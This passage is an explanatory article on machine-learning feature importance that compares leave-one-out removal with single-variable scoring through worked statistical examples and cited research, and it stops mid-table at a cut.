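# Feature importance in machine learning: what leave-one-out removal and best-first single-variable scoring measure

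## What an importance score compares

Feature importance is the part of machine learning that puts a number on how much each input variable matters for predicting an outcome. A hospital with forty measurements per patient may want to know which of them a risk model needs. Two simple procedures produce such numbers. In leave-one-out removal, an analyst deletes one variable, trains the model again and records how much worse the predictions get. In best-first single-variable scoring, the analyst trains a model on one variable and nothing else, records how well it predicts, does the same for every other variable and ranks the best first. (Computer scientists also use "best-first" for a way of searching through subsets of features. Here it means only the ranking of variables scored alone.)

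Leave-one-out removal and best-first single-variable scoring can rank the same variables very differently. Only in some settings does the common explanation hold, that removal measures a variable's unique information while single-variable scoring measures everything a model could learn from it. Identifying those settings requires a few definitions.

### Features, targets, loss and risk

A feature is one measured quantity that a model receives as input. Statisticians also call it a covariate, a predictor or a regressor. The target, written Y, is the quantity the model predicts. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses bike-sharing data as its motivating example. The target is the number of bicycles rented in a day, and the 12 features include temperature, wind speed, season and day of the week.

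A loss function turns one prediction and one outcome into a penalty. The usual loss for numerical targets is squared error, so a forecast of 4,000 rentals on a day with 4,500 has a loss of 500², or 250,000. For categorical targets, the model usually outputs probabilities, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave the true class a probability of one half, and 3 bits if it gave one eighth. Risk is a model's expected loss on new data from the same source.

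A learner, such as the random forest algorithm with given settings, is a procedure that takes a data set and returns a model. Retraining, or refitting, means running the learner again after changing which features are in the data. The new model has new parameters, so it can use the remaining features to make up for some of the information lost when a feature is removed. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and feeds them to an already trained model, which cannot adjust in this way.

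### The predictive value of a set of features

Let S be any set of features, possibly empty. Its predictive value is

v(S) = (risk of the best constant guess) − (risk of the best predictor that uses only the features in S).

"Best" means best among all possible functions, regardless of which kind of model an analyst prefers. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call v(S) universal predictive power. The empty set has a value of zero. Adding a feature can never lower v, because the best predictor can ignore it. Nobody knows the best predictor for real data, but Covert and colleagues describe estimating v(S) by training a model on the features in S, finding the best constant prediction, and subtracting the model's measured loss from the constant's.

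What v(S) means depends on the loss. Take squared error first. If an analyst must name a single number for an uncertain quantity, the expected squared error equals the variance of that quantity plus the squared distance between the number and the mean. The mean is therefore the best choice. With no features the best guess is the overall mean of Y, and the risk is Var(Y). With the features in S the best guess is E[Y | S], the mean of Y among cases that share those feature values, and the risk is the variance left over within such groups, averaged across them. The law of total variance splits Var(Y) into this leftover part and the variance of the group means, so

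v(S) = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | S)] = Var(E[Y | S]).

This is the explained variance, which measures how much the best prediction varies from case to case. Dividing it by Var(Y) gives R², the share of variance explained.

Under cross-entropy, the best predictor outputs the true probabilities of the classes given what it has. With no features these are the overall frequencies, and the risk is the entropy H(Y), the standard measure of uncertainty about Y. With the features in S the risk falls to H(Y | S), the uncertainty that remains on average once they are known. Then

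v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S) = I(Y; S),

which is the mutual information between the target and the features, the reduction in uncertainty about one from knowing the other. Suppose that Y is a fair coin flip and a sensor reports it correctly nine times in ten, whichever side lands up. Before the reading the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is about 0.47 bits, so the sensor carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

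Conditional mutual information is the further reduction when other features are already known. In terms of v it is the step from S to S plus one more feature j:

v(S with j) − v(S) = I(Y; j | S).

If the analyst gets a second display wired to the same sensor, that display carries 0.53 bits on its own but adds none once the first display is known. For squared error, the parallel quantity is the average drop in leftover variance when feature j joins S. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) builds on this parallel, treating the gain from an added variable as a reduction in either entropy or error variance.

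The parallel is inexact because explained variance can be zero even when the target depends on the features, while mutual information cannot. Ewald and colleagues construct a target whose mean depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. The second feature has no value under squared error because it never changes the best prediction, but it is useful for estimating the chance of an extreme outcome.

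A feature's importance always depends on the loss used to measure performance, and other measures can also miss information that a feature carries. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) allows any measure of predictiveness that suits the task, including classification accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no target is "yes" in 90% of cases, and a feature divides the cases into two equal halves with rates of 85% and 95%. The best single guess is "yes" in both halves, so the feature adds nothing to accuracy, although it carries about 0.02 bits of information about the target.

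### A running example

Let X1 and X2 be standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation r, and let

Y = X1 + X2 + noise,

where the noise is normal, has mean 0 and is independent of both features. The loss is squared error.

Given only X1, the expected value of X2 is r·X1, so the best prediction of Y is (1 + r)·X1, which has variance (1 + r)². By symmetry, the same holds for X2. Given both features, the best prediction is X1 + X2, which has variance 2 + 2r. For r = 0.8 and an illustrative noise variance of 1, the values are as follows:

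| Features known | Best prediction of Y | Risk | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.60 | 0 |
| X1 | 1.8 · X1 | 1.36 | 3.24 |
| X2 | 1.8 · X2 | 1.36 | 3.24 |
| X1 and X2 | X1 + X2 | 1.00 | 3.60 |

A different noise variance would shift every risk by the same amount and would not change the last column, but more noise would reduce the mutual information. For normal variables, mutual information is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of Y's total variance to its leftover variance, which is 0.88 bits for either feature alone and 1.10 bits for the pair.

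### Two differences between sets

Both importance scores are differences in v. For a feature j,

leave-one-out score = v(all features) − v(all features except j),

single-variable score = v(j alone) − v(no features) = v(j alone).

The two comparisons sit at opposite ends of the same function. Ten features form 1,024 possible sets. The ten leave-one-out scores draw on 11 of these, the full set and the ten sets of nine. The ten single-variable scores draw on another 11, the empty set and the ten single features. Neither procedure touches the 1,002 sets in between. (Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding features, do use them.)

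The two comparisons give a feature the same score if it adds the same amount to v whichever other features are present. Covert and colleagues point out that this happens only in very simple cases. It does not happen in the running example, where the separate values of X1 and X2 sum to 6.48 but the pair is worth 3.60.

Which comparison an analyst wants depends on the decision. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with several biomarkers and a disease to predict. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all. The comparison with the empty set is relevant to this unconditional association. If the doctor instead wants to know whether a particular blood test is necessary for the best possible prediction when all the other results are in, the question is about conditional association, and the relevant comparison is with the full set. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen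 (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, similarly assign single-variable value to screening or judging a cheap measurement on its own, and leave-one-out value to deciding whether to buy one more measurement.

The pair has many names because several fields developed it separately. LOCO, short for leave-one-covariate-out, is probably the most common in recent papers, and *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of feature selection methods, lists it as "leave-one-out". Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a package for the statistical language R, pair it with LOCI, leave-one-covariate-in. The book chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* replaces "covariate" with "feature", and Parr and Turgutlu, in *Feature importances for scikit-learn machine learning models*, write of dropping a column. *Package {relaimpo}*, a manual for regression software,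 labels the two "last" and "first", after the point at which a variable enters the regression. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer "algorithm reliance" for removal with retraining, because the two models share a training algorithm.

| Leave-one-out score | Single-variable score | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | LOCI | Ewald and colleagues; Burk and colleagues |
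| LOFO | – | *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* |
| drop-column importance | – | Parr and Turgutlu |
| feature ablation | univariate predictors | Covert and colleagues |
| conditional importance | marginal importance | Yasenov and Adams-Cohen |
| last | first | *Package {relaimpo}* |
| algorithm reliance, "necessity" | "sufficiency" | Fisher and colleagues |

Removing a whole group of features at once is called leave-one-group-out (LOGO), though Burk and colleagues use the term WVIM, short for Williamson's variable importance measure. *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks* (2021) describes "knock-out" and "knock-in" strategies for ranking whole blocks of inputs.

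### Importance in the data, in a model and in a sample

Because v(S) involves only the best possible predictors, any difference in v depends only on the distribution the data come from. This is population importance, which Williamson and colleagues call intrinsic importance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes work on "oracle" prediction that treats importance as a property of the joint distribution of features and target.

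Model reliance is how much the performance of one particular trained model depends on a feature. Fisher and colleagues define it as the model's expected loss when the feature's values come from unrelated cases, divided by the model's ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance.

In the running example, a model's reliance on a feature can differ greatly from that feature's importance in the population. A model that predicts 1.8·X1 does not rely on X2 at all, yet its risk is 1.36, not far above the minimum of 1.00. A second model that predicts 1.8·X2 has the same risk and does not rely on X1. The two features are interchangeable in the population, so they must be equally important there. An auditor who examined only one of these models would learn what drives its predictions, which may be the purpose of the audit,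 but would get a lopsided picture of the data. Fisher and colleagues centre their paper on the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict well.

Removing a feature and retraining compares two trained models, so, as Fisher and colleagues argue, it does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* likewise concludes that, with retraining, the score describes how the learner responds to a missing column rather than how a single model behaves. Burk and colleagues accordingly distinguish three targets of analysis: the fitted model, the learner and the process that generated the data. Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, expresses nearly the same division as plain questions. The question for the learner is "how important or replaceable is this feature in a model like this?"

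Dorador also objects that speaking of "the" importance of a variable in the population assumes a single true model, when several explanations may fit the same phenomenon. This is a strong objection to inferring importance from the form of one model, but a much weaker one to v(S), which depends on the lowest achievable risk and not on which function achieves it.

An analyst computes importance from limited data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide the gap between this estimate and population importance into model error and estimation error. Model error is the difference between the population value and the value the fitted models would give on unlimited new data. It arises when the learner is too rigid, such as a linear model fitted to a curved relationship, or when the training sample is small. Estimation error comes from evaluating those models on a finite test set. A larger test set reduces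 estimation error but does not help a learner that cannot represent the relationship, which is why Burk and colleagues recommend approximating the best predictor by searching across several model classes or combining them. Under squared error, if the fitted models with and without the feature both converge to the best predictors for their feature sets, the difference in their risks converges to the population leave-one-out score. Before they converge, the estimated score can be negative, although the population score never is.

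## Leave-one-out: removing a variable and retraining

An analyst who wants leave-one-out scores for p features has to train p + 1 models, one on everything and one for each feature with that feature missing. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* sets out the steps in roughly this form:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a model on all p features and measure its average loss on the test set.
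3. Delete the column for feature j from both sets, run the same learner on the reduced training set, and measure the new model's average loss on the reduced test set.
4. Subtract the loss in step 2 from the loss in step 3.
5. Put the column back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next feature.

In symbols, if f is the model trained on everything, f₋ⱼ the model trained without feature j, and L the loss, then

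estimated score of j = average of L(Y, f₋ⱼ) − average of L(Y, f),

with both averages taken over the test set. Some analysts divide the two losses instead. In the running example, removing X1 raises the risk from 1.00 to 1.36, a difference of 0.36 and a ratio of 1.36. If the noise variance were 10, the difference would still be 0.36 but the ratio would fall to 1.036, so ratios from targets with different amounts of noise are hard to compare.

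The test set matters because adding a column to a least-squares regression never worsens its fit to the training data. On the training data, even a column of random numbers looks slightly useful.

Most learners have settings that an analyst tunes by trial, such as the depth of a decision tree. Step 3 doesn't specify whether to reuse the full model's settings or tune again for each missing feature. Reusing them keeps the new models close to the original. Tuning again takes far more computation, but less of the score then comes from badly fitted models. An analyst interested in population importance should tune again, since v(S) is based on the best predictor for each set of features.

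The number of training runs grows with the number of features. The bike-sharing data, with 12 features, require 13 runs, and a genetic data set with 20,000 features requires 20,001. *SelectArena* uses LightGBM, a fast learner based on decision trees, but still describes the method as computationally demanding on high-dimensional data.

Several methods avoid fully retraining the model for each removed variable. In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) train the full network once. To remove a feature, they replace its values with their mean. They then treat the network as a linear function of small changes in its parameters and use a penalised regression to find the parameter change that best corrects the predictions. They prove error bounds and report accuracy close to full retraining at nearly the speed of no retraining. *Variable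 Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) extends lazy training to yes-or-no targets.

The LOCO-MP method starts from an ensemble of small models, each trained on a few randomly chosen cases and features. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) explains that averaging the models trained without feature j gives the reduced model with no further training. The resulting scores describe that ensemble, which may not be the model an analyst plans to use.

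### Why an estimate can be negative

The population score is never negative, but an estimate can be. A model trained on limited data usually gives a useless column some weight, and this adds error on new cases.

For linear regression, the size of the effect is known. With n training cases, p normally distributed features of mean zero, no intercept and noise variance σ², the expected test error of least squares is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)). With 100 cases, this is 1.112σ² for ten features and 1.100σ² for nine, so if the tenth feature is useless, its expected score is about −0.012σ². A feature whose population score is positive but below roughly 0.01σ² would also score negative on average. A negative score is a reason to drop a feature from this learner at this sample size, but it does not prove that the feature carries no information.

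Random variation in training can do much more damage. The software group mlr-org gives a worked example with 2,000 simulated cases and the target

Y = 2·X1·X2 + X3 + noise,

where the features are independent standard normal variables, the noise has variance 0.25, and two further columns are pure noise. The population scores follow directly. Without X1, the best prediction is X3 alone, and the risk rises by the variance of 2·X1·X2, which is 4. (X1 and X2 help only in combination, so their scores consist of joint information, which has its own section below.) The tutorial scores a small neural network twice on the same split of the data:

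| Feature | Population score | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 | 2.80 | 3.98 |
| X2 | 4 | 2.82 | 3.98 |
| X3 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.80 |
| noise column 1 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.53 |
| noise column 2 | 0 | −0.57 | 0.69 |

The first run averages 30 refits for each removed feature but trains the full network only once. That network happened to be poor, with a squared error of 1.64 where 0.25 was achievable. Every score subtracts this inflated error, so all five are too low. Repeating only the refits cannot correct this. The tutorial also uses three different splits, with a new full network for each and ten refits per feature. The scores for X1, X2 and X3 are then 4.03, 3.92 and 1.31, and those for the noise columns are 0.24 and 0.35. The noise columns still score above zero because some of the refitted networks are poor too.

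*Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* mentions a variant that replaces the column with a shuffled copy before retraining. This keeps the number of columns the same in both models, but the shuffling adds randomness.

### The linear case

How much a feature loses to its correlated neighbours is easiest to see in a linear model. Let

Y = b1·X1 + b2·X2 + noise,

where X1 and X2 are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and the noise is independent of both. Given X2, the expected value of X1 is r·X2. So X1 = r·X2 + e, where the remainder e is independent of X2 and has variance 1 − r². Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

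Y = (b1·r + b2)·X2 + b1·e + noise.

A model trained without X1 can learn the new coefficient b1·r + b2, which includes the part of X1's contribution that X2 can supply. It has no access to b1·e. Its risk is therefore the noise variance plus b1²(1 − r²), while the risk with both features is the noise variance alone. The difference is

leave-one-out score of X1 = b1²(1 − r²),

which is also the result of Gao and colleagues. For b1 = 1:

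| Correlation r | Score of X1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 |

X1's score does not depend on the sign of r or the size of b2. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the score by only a quarter, but the score drops steeply as the correlation approaches 1.

In the running example r is 0.8, so each feature scores 0.36. The two scores add up to 0.72, a fifth of the 3.60 that the pair explains. The scores are low because the model is retrained. Gao and colleagues show that setting X1 to its mean in the full model, without retraining, raises the loss by b1², which is 1.00 here, regardless of the correlation.

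With more than two features, the score is bⱼ² times the variance left in feature j after the best linear prediction from all the others. A feature can therefore score zero without being strongly correlated with any single other feature. For example, if ten independent features each have variance 1 and an eleventh equals their sum divided by √10, the eleventh has a correlation of only 0.32 with each of the ten. Together, though, the ten determine it exactly, so its score is zero even if it is the only feature in the equation for Y.

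A similar formula holds for nonlinear relationships. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that under squared error

leave-one-out score of j = E[Var(E[Y | all features] | all features except j)].

The score for feature j is the average variance of the best full prediction among cases that agree on every other feature. In the running example, the full prediction is X1 + X2. Among cases with the same X2, it varies only through the part of X1 that X2 does not predict. That part has variance 0.36, so the score for X1 is 0.36.

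### From "usefulness" to LOCO

Regression analysts used the same comparison long before machine learning. *Use of Marginal R2 and Partial r2 in a Multiple Regression Analysis* (Harp, 1967), published in an agricultural economics journal, reviewed two ways to report each variable's contribution to R². A year later, Richard Darlington's *Multiple Regression in Psychological Research and Practice* gave psychologists the term "usefulness". *Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression (2 of 3)* defines usefulness as the drop in R² when a variable is left out of the regression. In its example, high-school grades, SAT scores and letters of recommendation together predict college grades with an R² of 0.3997. The usefulness of the letters is how much R² falls when the regression is rerun without them.

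Usefulness is the leave-one-out score of a linear model divided by the variance of Y, usually calculated without a separate test set. In the running example, each feature's usefulness is 0.36/4.60, or about 0.08, out of a total R² of 0.78.

Lei and colleagues introduced the name LOCO in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016, journal version 2018). They wanted a measure that would make sense even when the working model is wrong, so they defined importance through prediction error instead of coefficients. They fit the full model and versions with one feature removed on half of the data, then compared their absolute errors on the other half. Because they computed the difference for each case, they could also see where a feature mattered. In a simulation with six features, one affected the target only when its value was negative, and leaving it out raised the error only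 for those values.

Lei and colleagues' larger demonstration has 200 cases and 500 features, of which five affect the target. The learner is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Trained on half of the cases, it kept 17 features, including all five relevant ones. They then removed each of the 17 in turn and refitted the model. On the other half of the data, the typical rise in error was well above zero for the five relevant features and close to zero for the other 12. The test was favourable because the features were independent, so none could stand in for a removed one. When features are correlated, refitting a learner of this kind may change more than the removed feature. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that the refitted model can select quite a different set of features.

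LOCO, as Lei and colleagues define it, applies to two particular fitted models. Williamson and colleagues defined the measure for the population instead, for single features and for groups of features. Their framework also covers the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) describes the population measure as a nonparametric extension of the classical R², one that does not assume a linear model or any other fixed form.

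### What a score implies about dependence

If the target Y is independent of feature j given all the other features, adding j doesn't change the conditional distribution of Y. The best prediction therefore stays the same, and the population score is zero under any loss. So a nonzero population score implies that Y and j are dependent given the other features. Ewald and colleagues state this guarantee for squared error and cross-entropy.

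Whether a zero score implies independence depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the score is the conditional mutual information I(Y; j | all other features), which is zero only when Y and j are independent given the other features. For squared error, Du and colleagues prove that the score is zero exactly when the mean of Y given all the features equals its mean given all except j. A feature that changes only the spread of Y, as in the earlier example from Ewald and colleagues, therefore scores zero even though Y depends on it.

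Both directions require optimal models, and the guarantee can fail if the learner is too inflexible to fit the true relationship. Let X2 be standard normal, and let Y and X1 each equal X2² plus their own independent noise, where the noise in X1 has variance 0.5. Once X2 is known, X1 adds nothing, so its population score is zero. But a linear model cannot use X2, because X2 is uncorrelated with X2². It relies on X1 instead, and removing X1 raises its risk by 1.6. An analyst would wrongly conclude that X1 carries information about Y that X2 lacks.

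Conditional dependence also doesn't establish causation, because an unmeasured variable that affects both the feature and the target can produce a nonzero score. *Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression (2 of 3)* expresses doubt that anyone can validly rule out such variables without a controlled experiment.

### How correlated variables mask each other

Two features mask each other when each gets a low score because the other is still in the data. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* gives an extreme example, using a random forest trained on bike rentals in which temperature is one of the two most important features. Adding an exact copy of the temperature column and retraining makes both temperature columns score almost zero. Deleting either one loses no information, but deleting both would remove one of the best predictors.

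Low scores for two features therefore do not justify dropping both. In the running example, dropping one feature worsens performance by 0.36, while dropping both worsens it by 3.60.

Masking can also hide the variable that directly determines the target. Ewald and colleagues simulate five features in which X4 is X3 plus a little noise, and set

Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 + noise.

They report that removal with retraining singles out X5, and they treat X5 as the only feature associated with Y given the others. Strictly, X4 is also associated with Y given the others, because Y depends on X4's small noise term, which X3 does not contain. But if that term has a standard deviation of 0.1, as the reported errors suggest, the population score is only 0.02 for X4, compared with 2.01 for X5. An analyst would probably discard X4, although it appears in the equation as prominently as X5.

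Checking the correlations between features is sensible but can miss masking. Du and colleagues consider a feature X2 that is symmetric around zero and a second feature X1 = X2², which has zero correlation with X2. If Y depends only on X1, both features score zero, because X2 determines X1 when X1 is removed, and X1 is enough to predict Y when X2 is removed.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the measure. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls it "correlation bias" and proposes a modified score, the value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of all the others. In the running example, this changes each feature's score from 0.36 to 1.00. *Feature Importance* (2023) acknowledges that when a feature is perfectly correlated with the others, no data can reveal its decorrelated score, and any confidence interval would be infinitely long.

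Du and colleagues reply that low scores for redundant features are correct when the purpose is to select features, acquire new measurements or compress the data. They object only to using the scores to describe which inputs carry the predictive signal. This seems the better diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to drop one of two nearly identical blood tests needs to know what it would lose if it kept the other, and a decorrelated score would overstate that loss.

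### Removing groups, or one variable at a time

One remedy for masking is to remove correlated features together. The score of a group G is

v(all features) − v(all features except those in G),

and for the pair in the running example it is the full 3.60. It takes one refit per group, so it can also be cheaper than scoring every feature.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes groups based on subject knowledge from groups that an algorithm finds in the data. Some groups follow from how the data are stored. Analysts often encode the day of the week as seven columns of zeros and ones, one for each day. Any six of these columns determine the seventh. Each column therefore has a population score of zero, however much the day matters, and only removing all seven together gives a meaningful score.

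Grouping by subject knowledge is common in biology. *A unified approach to model-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, 2019) studies which features of HIV's outer protein predict resistance to an antibody called VRC01. Researchers running prevention trials of the antibody wanted a short list of features to examine, because testing all of them would leave little statistical power. The groups include the 35 positions where the antibody touches the protein, the positions that matter for the sugars attached to the protein, and positions outside the contact area that vary together with positions inside it. If only the contact positions are removed, the positions that vary with them stay in the data as a partial substitute, so groups can hide each other's importance just as single features can.

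*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) groups features by comparing their values. The software proposes readable features of DNA sequences and fits several kinds of simple model to them. In one task, six of nine models used the density of CpG, a two-letter DNA pattern, written in eight different forms. The software merged these forms into one concept because their values were nearly identical. If all eight had been in one model, removing any one of them and retraining would have barely reduced the model's performance.

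A group's score doesn't show which of its features matter. Adding features to a group can never lower its population score, so a comparison between a group of 35 features and a group of three partly reflects their sizes.

The other remedy is to remove the feature with the lowest score, then recompute all the remaining scores before considering another removal. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* recommends this whenever an analyst wants to drop more than one feature. In the bike data, deleting the copied temperature column restores the original data set, in which temperature scores highly. The analyst doesn't have to define groups in advance, but working down from 100 features to one takes 5,050 training runs, compared with 101 for a single round of scores.

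The order of removal can also be arbitrary. In the running example, X1 and X2 both score 0.36, so which one is removed first depends on chance variation in the sample, and the one that remains is not more important. If the analyst drops X2, the score of X1 rises from 0.36 to 3.24. This equals its single-variable score, because with no other feature left, X1 is compared with a constant guess.

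## Best-first: scoring each variable on its own

When only one feature remains, its score comes from a comparison with a constant guess. Best-first scoring makes this comparison for every feature from the start and never trains a model on several features together. The steps are:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Find the constant that best predicts the target in the training set, and measure its average loss on the test set.
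3. Train a model on feature j alone, and measure its average loss on the test set.
4. Subtract the loss in step 3 from the loss in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other feature, then sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.

In symbols, if c is the constant and gⱼ the model trained on feature j,

estimated score of j = average of L(Y, c) − average of L(Y, gⱼ),

with both averages taken over the test set. As before, c is the mean of Y under squared error and the set of class frequencies under cross-entropy. MCML (2025), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, calls a model that always returns c an "empty model", and Au and colleagues call it a null model.

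Best-first scoring needs about as many training runs as leave-one-out removal, but each run handles only one column. Reducing the amount of tuning is harder. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tune each learner once on all the features and reuse those settings for the one-variable models, but they warn that the settings may not suit the smaller problem. The mismatch is probably worse here than in leave-one-out removal, because a 40-column table is much more like a 39-column table than like a single column. A flexible learner can also overfit a single column, which may push that column's estimated score below zero.

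### The linear case

Take the same linear model as before,

Y = b1·X1 + b2·X2 + noise,

where X1 and X2 are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. A model that receives only X1 can still predict part of X2's contribution. Write X2 = r·X1 + e, where e is independent of X1. Substituting this into the equation gives

Y = (b1 + r·b2)·X1 + b2·e + noise.

The model learns the coefficient b1 + r·b2 and cannot predict the rest. Its predictions have variance (b1 + r·b2)², so

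single-variable score of X1 = (b1 + r·b2)².

The leave-one-out score, b1²(1 − r²), ignores b2 and the sign of r. The single-variable score depends on both. For b1 = b2 = 1, the scores of either feature are:

| Correlation r | Single-variable score | Leave-one-out score | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 3.60 |
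| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

In the running example, where r is 0.8, the two single-variable scores add up to 180% of what the pair explains, because most of the information about Y in one feature is also in the other. When the coefficients are equal, the single-variable scores sum to (1 + r) times what the pair explains, and the leave-one-out scores sum to (1 − r) times that amount. When r is negative, the effects of X1 and X2 partly cancel, and a feature's single-variable score can be lower than its leave-one-out score.

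Covert and colleagues point out that the squared correlation between a feature and the target equals the share of variance that a one-variable linear model explains. In the running example, X1 and Y have a correlation of 0.84, and 0.84² is about 0.70, the same as 3.24/4.60. An analyst who uses linear models can therefore rank features by the size of their correlation with the target, without training a model for each one.

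### Credit for proxies

A proxy is a feature that predicts the target only because it is correlated with another feature that does. Set b1 = 1, b2 = 0 and r = 0.9, so that Y = X1 + noise and X2 has no part in the equation:

| Feature | Single-variable score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| X2 (proxy) | 0.81 | 0 |

Alone, X2 explains 81% of what X1 explains, yet removing it from the full model costs nothing.

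The simulation by Ewald and colleagues contains a closer proxy. The target Y depends on X4 and X5, and X3 is associated with Y only because X4 is a slightly noisy copy of X3. Single-variable scoring correctly identifies all three features as associated with Y. If the noise in X4 has a standard deviation of 0.1, the population scores are 1.00 for X3, 1.01 for X4 and 1.00 for X5, so they hardly distinguish X3 from the two features in the equation for Y.

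A proxy can even rank first. Suppose that Y is the sum of ten independent features, each with variance 1, plus noise. An eleventh column holds the sum of the ten features divided by √10, much like a questionnaire's total score. This column scores 10, which is all the predictable variance in Y, while each of the ten features scores 1.

These scores correctly measure how much each variable helps prediction on its own. In the first example, someone who could measure only X2 would reduce the squared error by 0.81. But the score does not show that X2 affects Y or that a model with X1 also needs X2.

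### "Total learnable task information"

The single-variable score can be described as measuring a feature's total learnable task information. "Task" limits this to information about the target. "Total" means that the score includes all the information the feature provides about the target on its own, even if other features provide it too. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of method by how they treat this shared information. Methods for explaining data aim to give a feature full credit for it, while methods for selecting features aim to give no credit for it.

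"Total" does not cover information that appears only when several features are known together, the subject of the next section.

The word "learnable" matters because a trained model finds only patterns that its model class can represent and that are detectable in the available data. With cross-entropy loss and the best possible predictor, the single-variable score is the mutual information I(Y; j), but a real model may capture much less.

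### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give "learnable" an exact meaning. They start with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In standard information theory, the message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but almost none of that information is usable by anyone else.

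Their measure limits the predictor to a set of models V, which they call a predictive family. (This V is unrelated to the predictive value v.) Each model f in V takes either a value of X or a blank input, and returns a probability distribution for Y. The definitions are

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log f[X](Y) among models f in V,

H_V(Y) = the same quantity when the input is blank,

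I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The last line defines V-information, or usable information. It is the single-variable score under cross-entropy, but uses the best predictor in V instead of the best possible predictor. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that, for any distribution a model in V can return, V contains a model that ignores its input and always returns that distribution. This ensures that usable information is never negative.

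Squared error fits the same definition. Let every model in V predict a normal distribution for Y with a variance of one half, centred on some linear function of X. The negative natural logarithm of that distribution's density at y is

(y − prediction)² + a constant.

The constant cancels in the subtraction, leaving the drop in squared error. Xu and colleagues show that the usable information is then R² times the variance of Y. If another class of functions replaces the linear ones, the same subtraction gives the single-variable score for that class.

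The choice of class can decide everything. Let X be standard normal and Y = X², so that Y has variance 2 and X determines it completely. The relationship is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line is flat:

| Models allowed | Best prediction of Y | Score of X |
|---|---|---|
| linear functions | 1 | 0 |
| one value for X between −1.5 and 1.5, another outside | 0.55 inside, 3.91 outside | 1.30 |
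| all functions | X² | 2.00 |

A linear model explains none of the variance. A crude rule with two cut-points explains 65% of it, and a flexible learner such as an ensemble of decision trees can place many more cuts and come close to 2.00 with enough data.

Changing the model class can also reverse a ranking. If Y = X² + 0.5·Z, where Z is a standard normal feature independent of X, then Z ranks first with a linear model, scoring 0.25 to X's zero. With flexible models, Z still scores 0.25, but X scores 2.00 and ranks first.

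How the analyst codes a column matters for the same reason. Replacing X with X² raises the column's score under a linear model from 0 to 2.00. Transforming a feature can increase its usable information about the target, even though the data processing inequality shows that it can't increase their mutual information. Xu and colleagues see this as a strength of the measure because it explains why neural networks benefit from converting raw pixels into more convenient features.

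Limited data restrict what is learnable too. Xu and colleagues estimate usable information from N cases and bound the error, provided that the log-probabilities stay between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

4·R + 2B·√(2·ln(1/δ)/N),

where R (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily the models in V can fit random noise. R usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many cases halve the bound. A richer class can represent more relationships but has a larger R, so an analyst with little data may learn more from a simpler class.

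### What later research has done with the idea

Much of the later research scores parts of a text instead of columns in a table. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, examine SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. A model must judge whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. They train the language model BERT on different versions of the input and once on an empty string, which plays the part of the constant guess. The average gains over the empty string, in bits, are:

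| Correct answer | Both sentences | Hypothesis alone | Premise alone |
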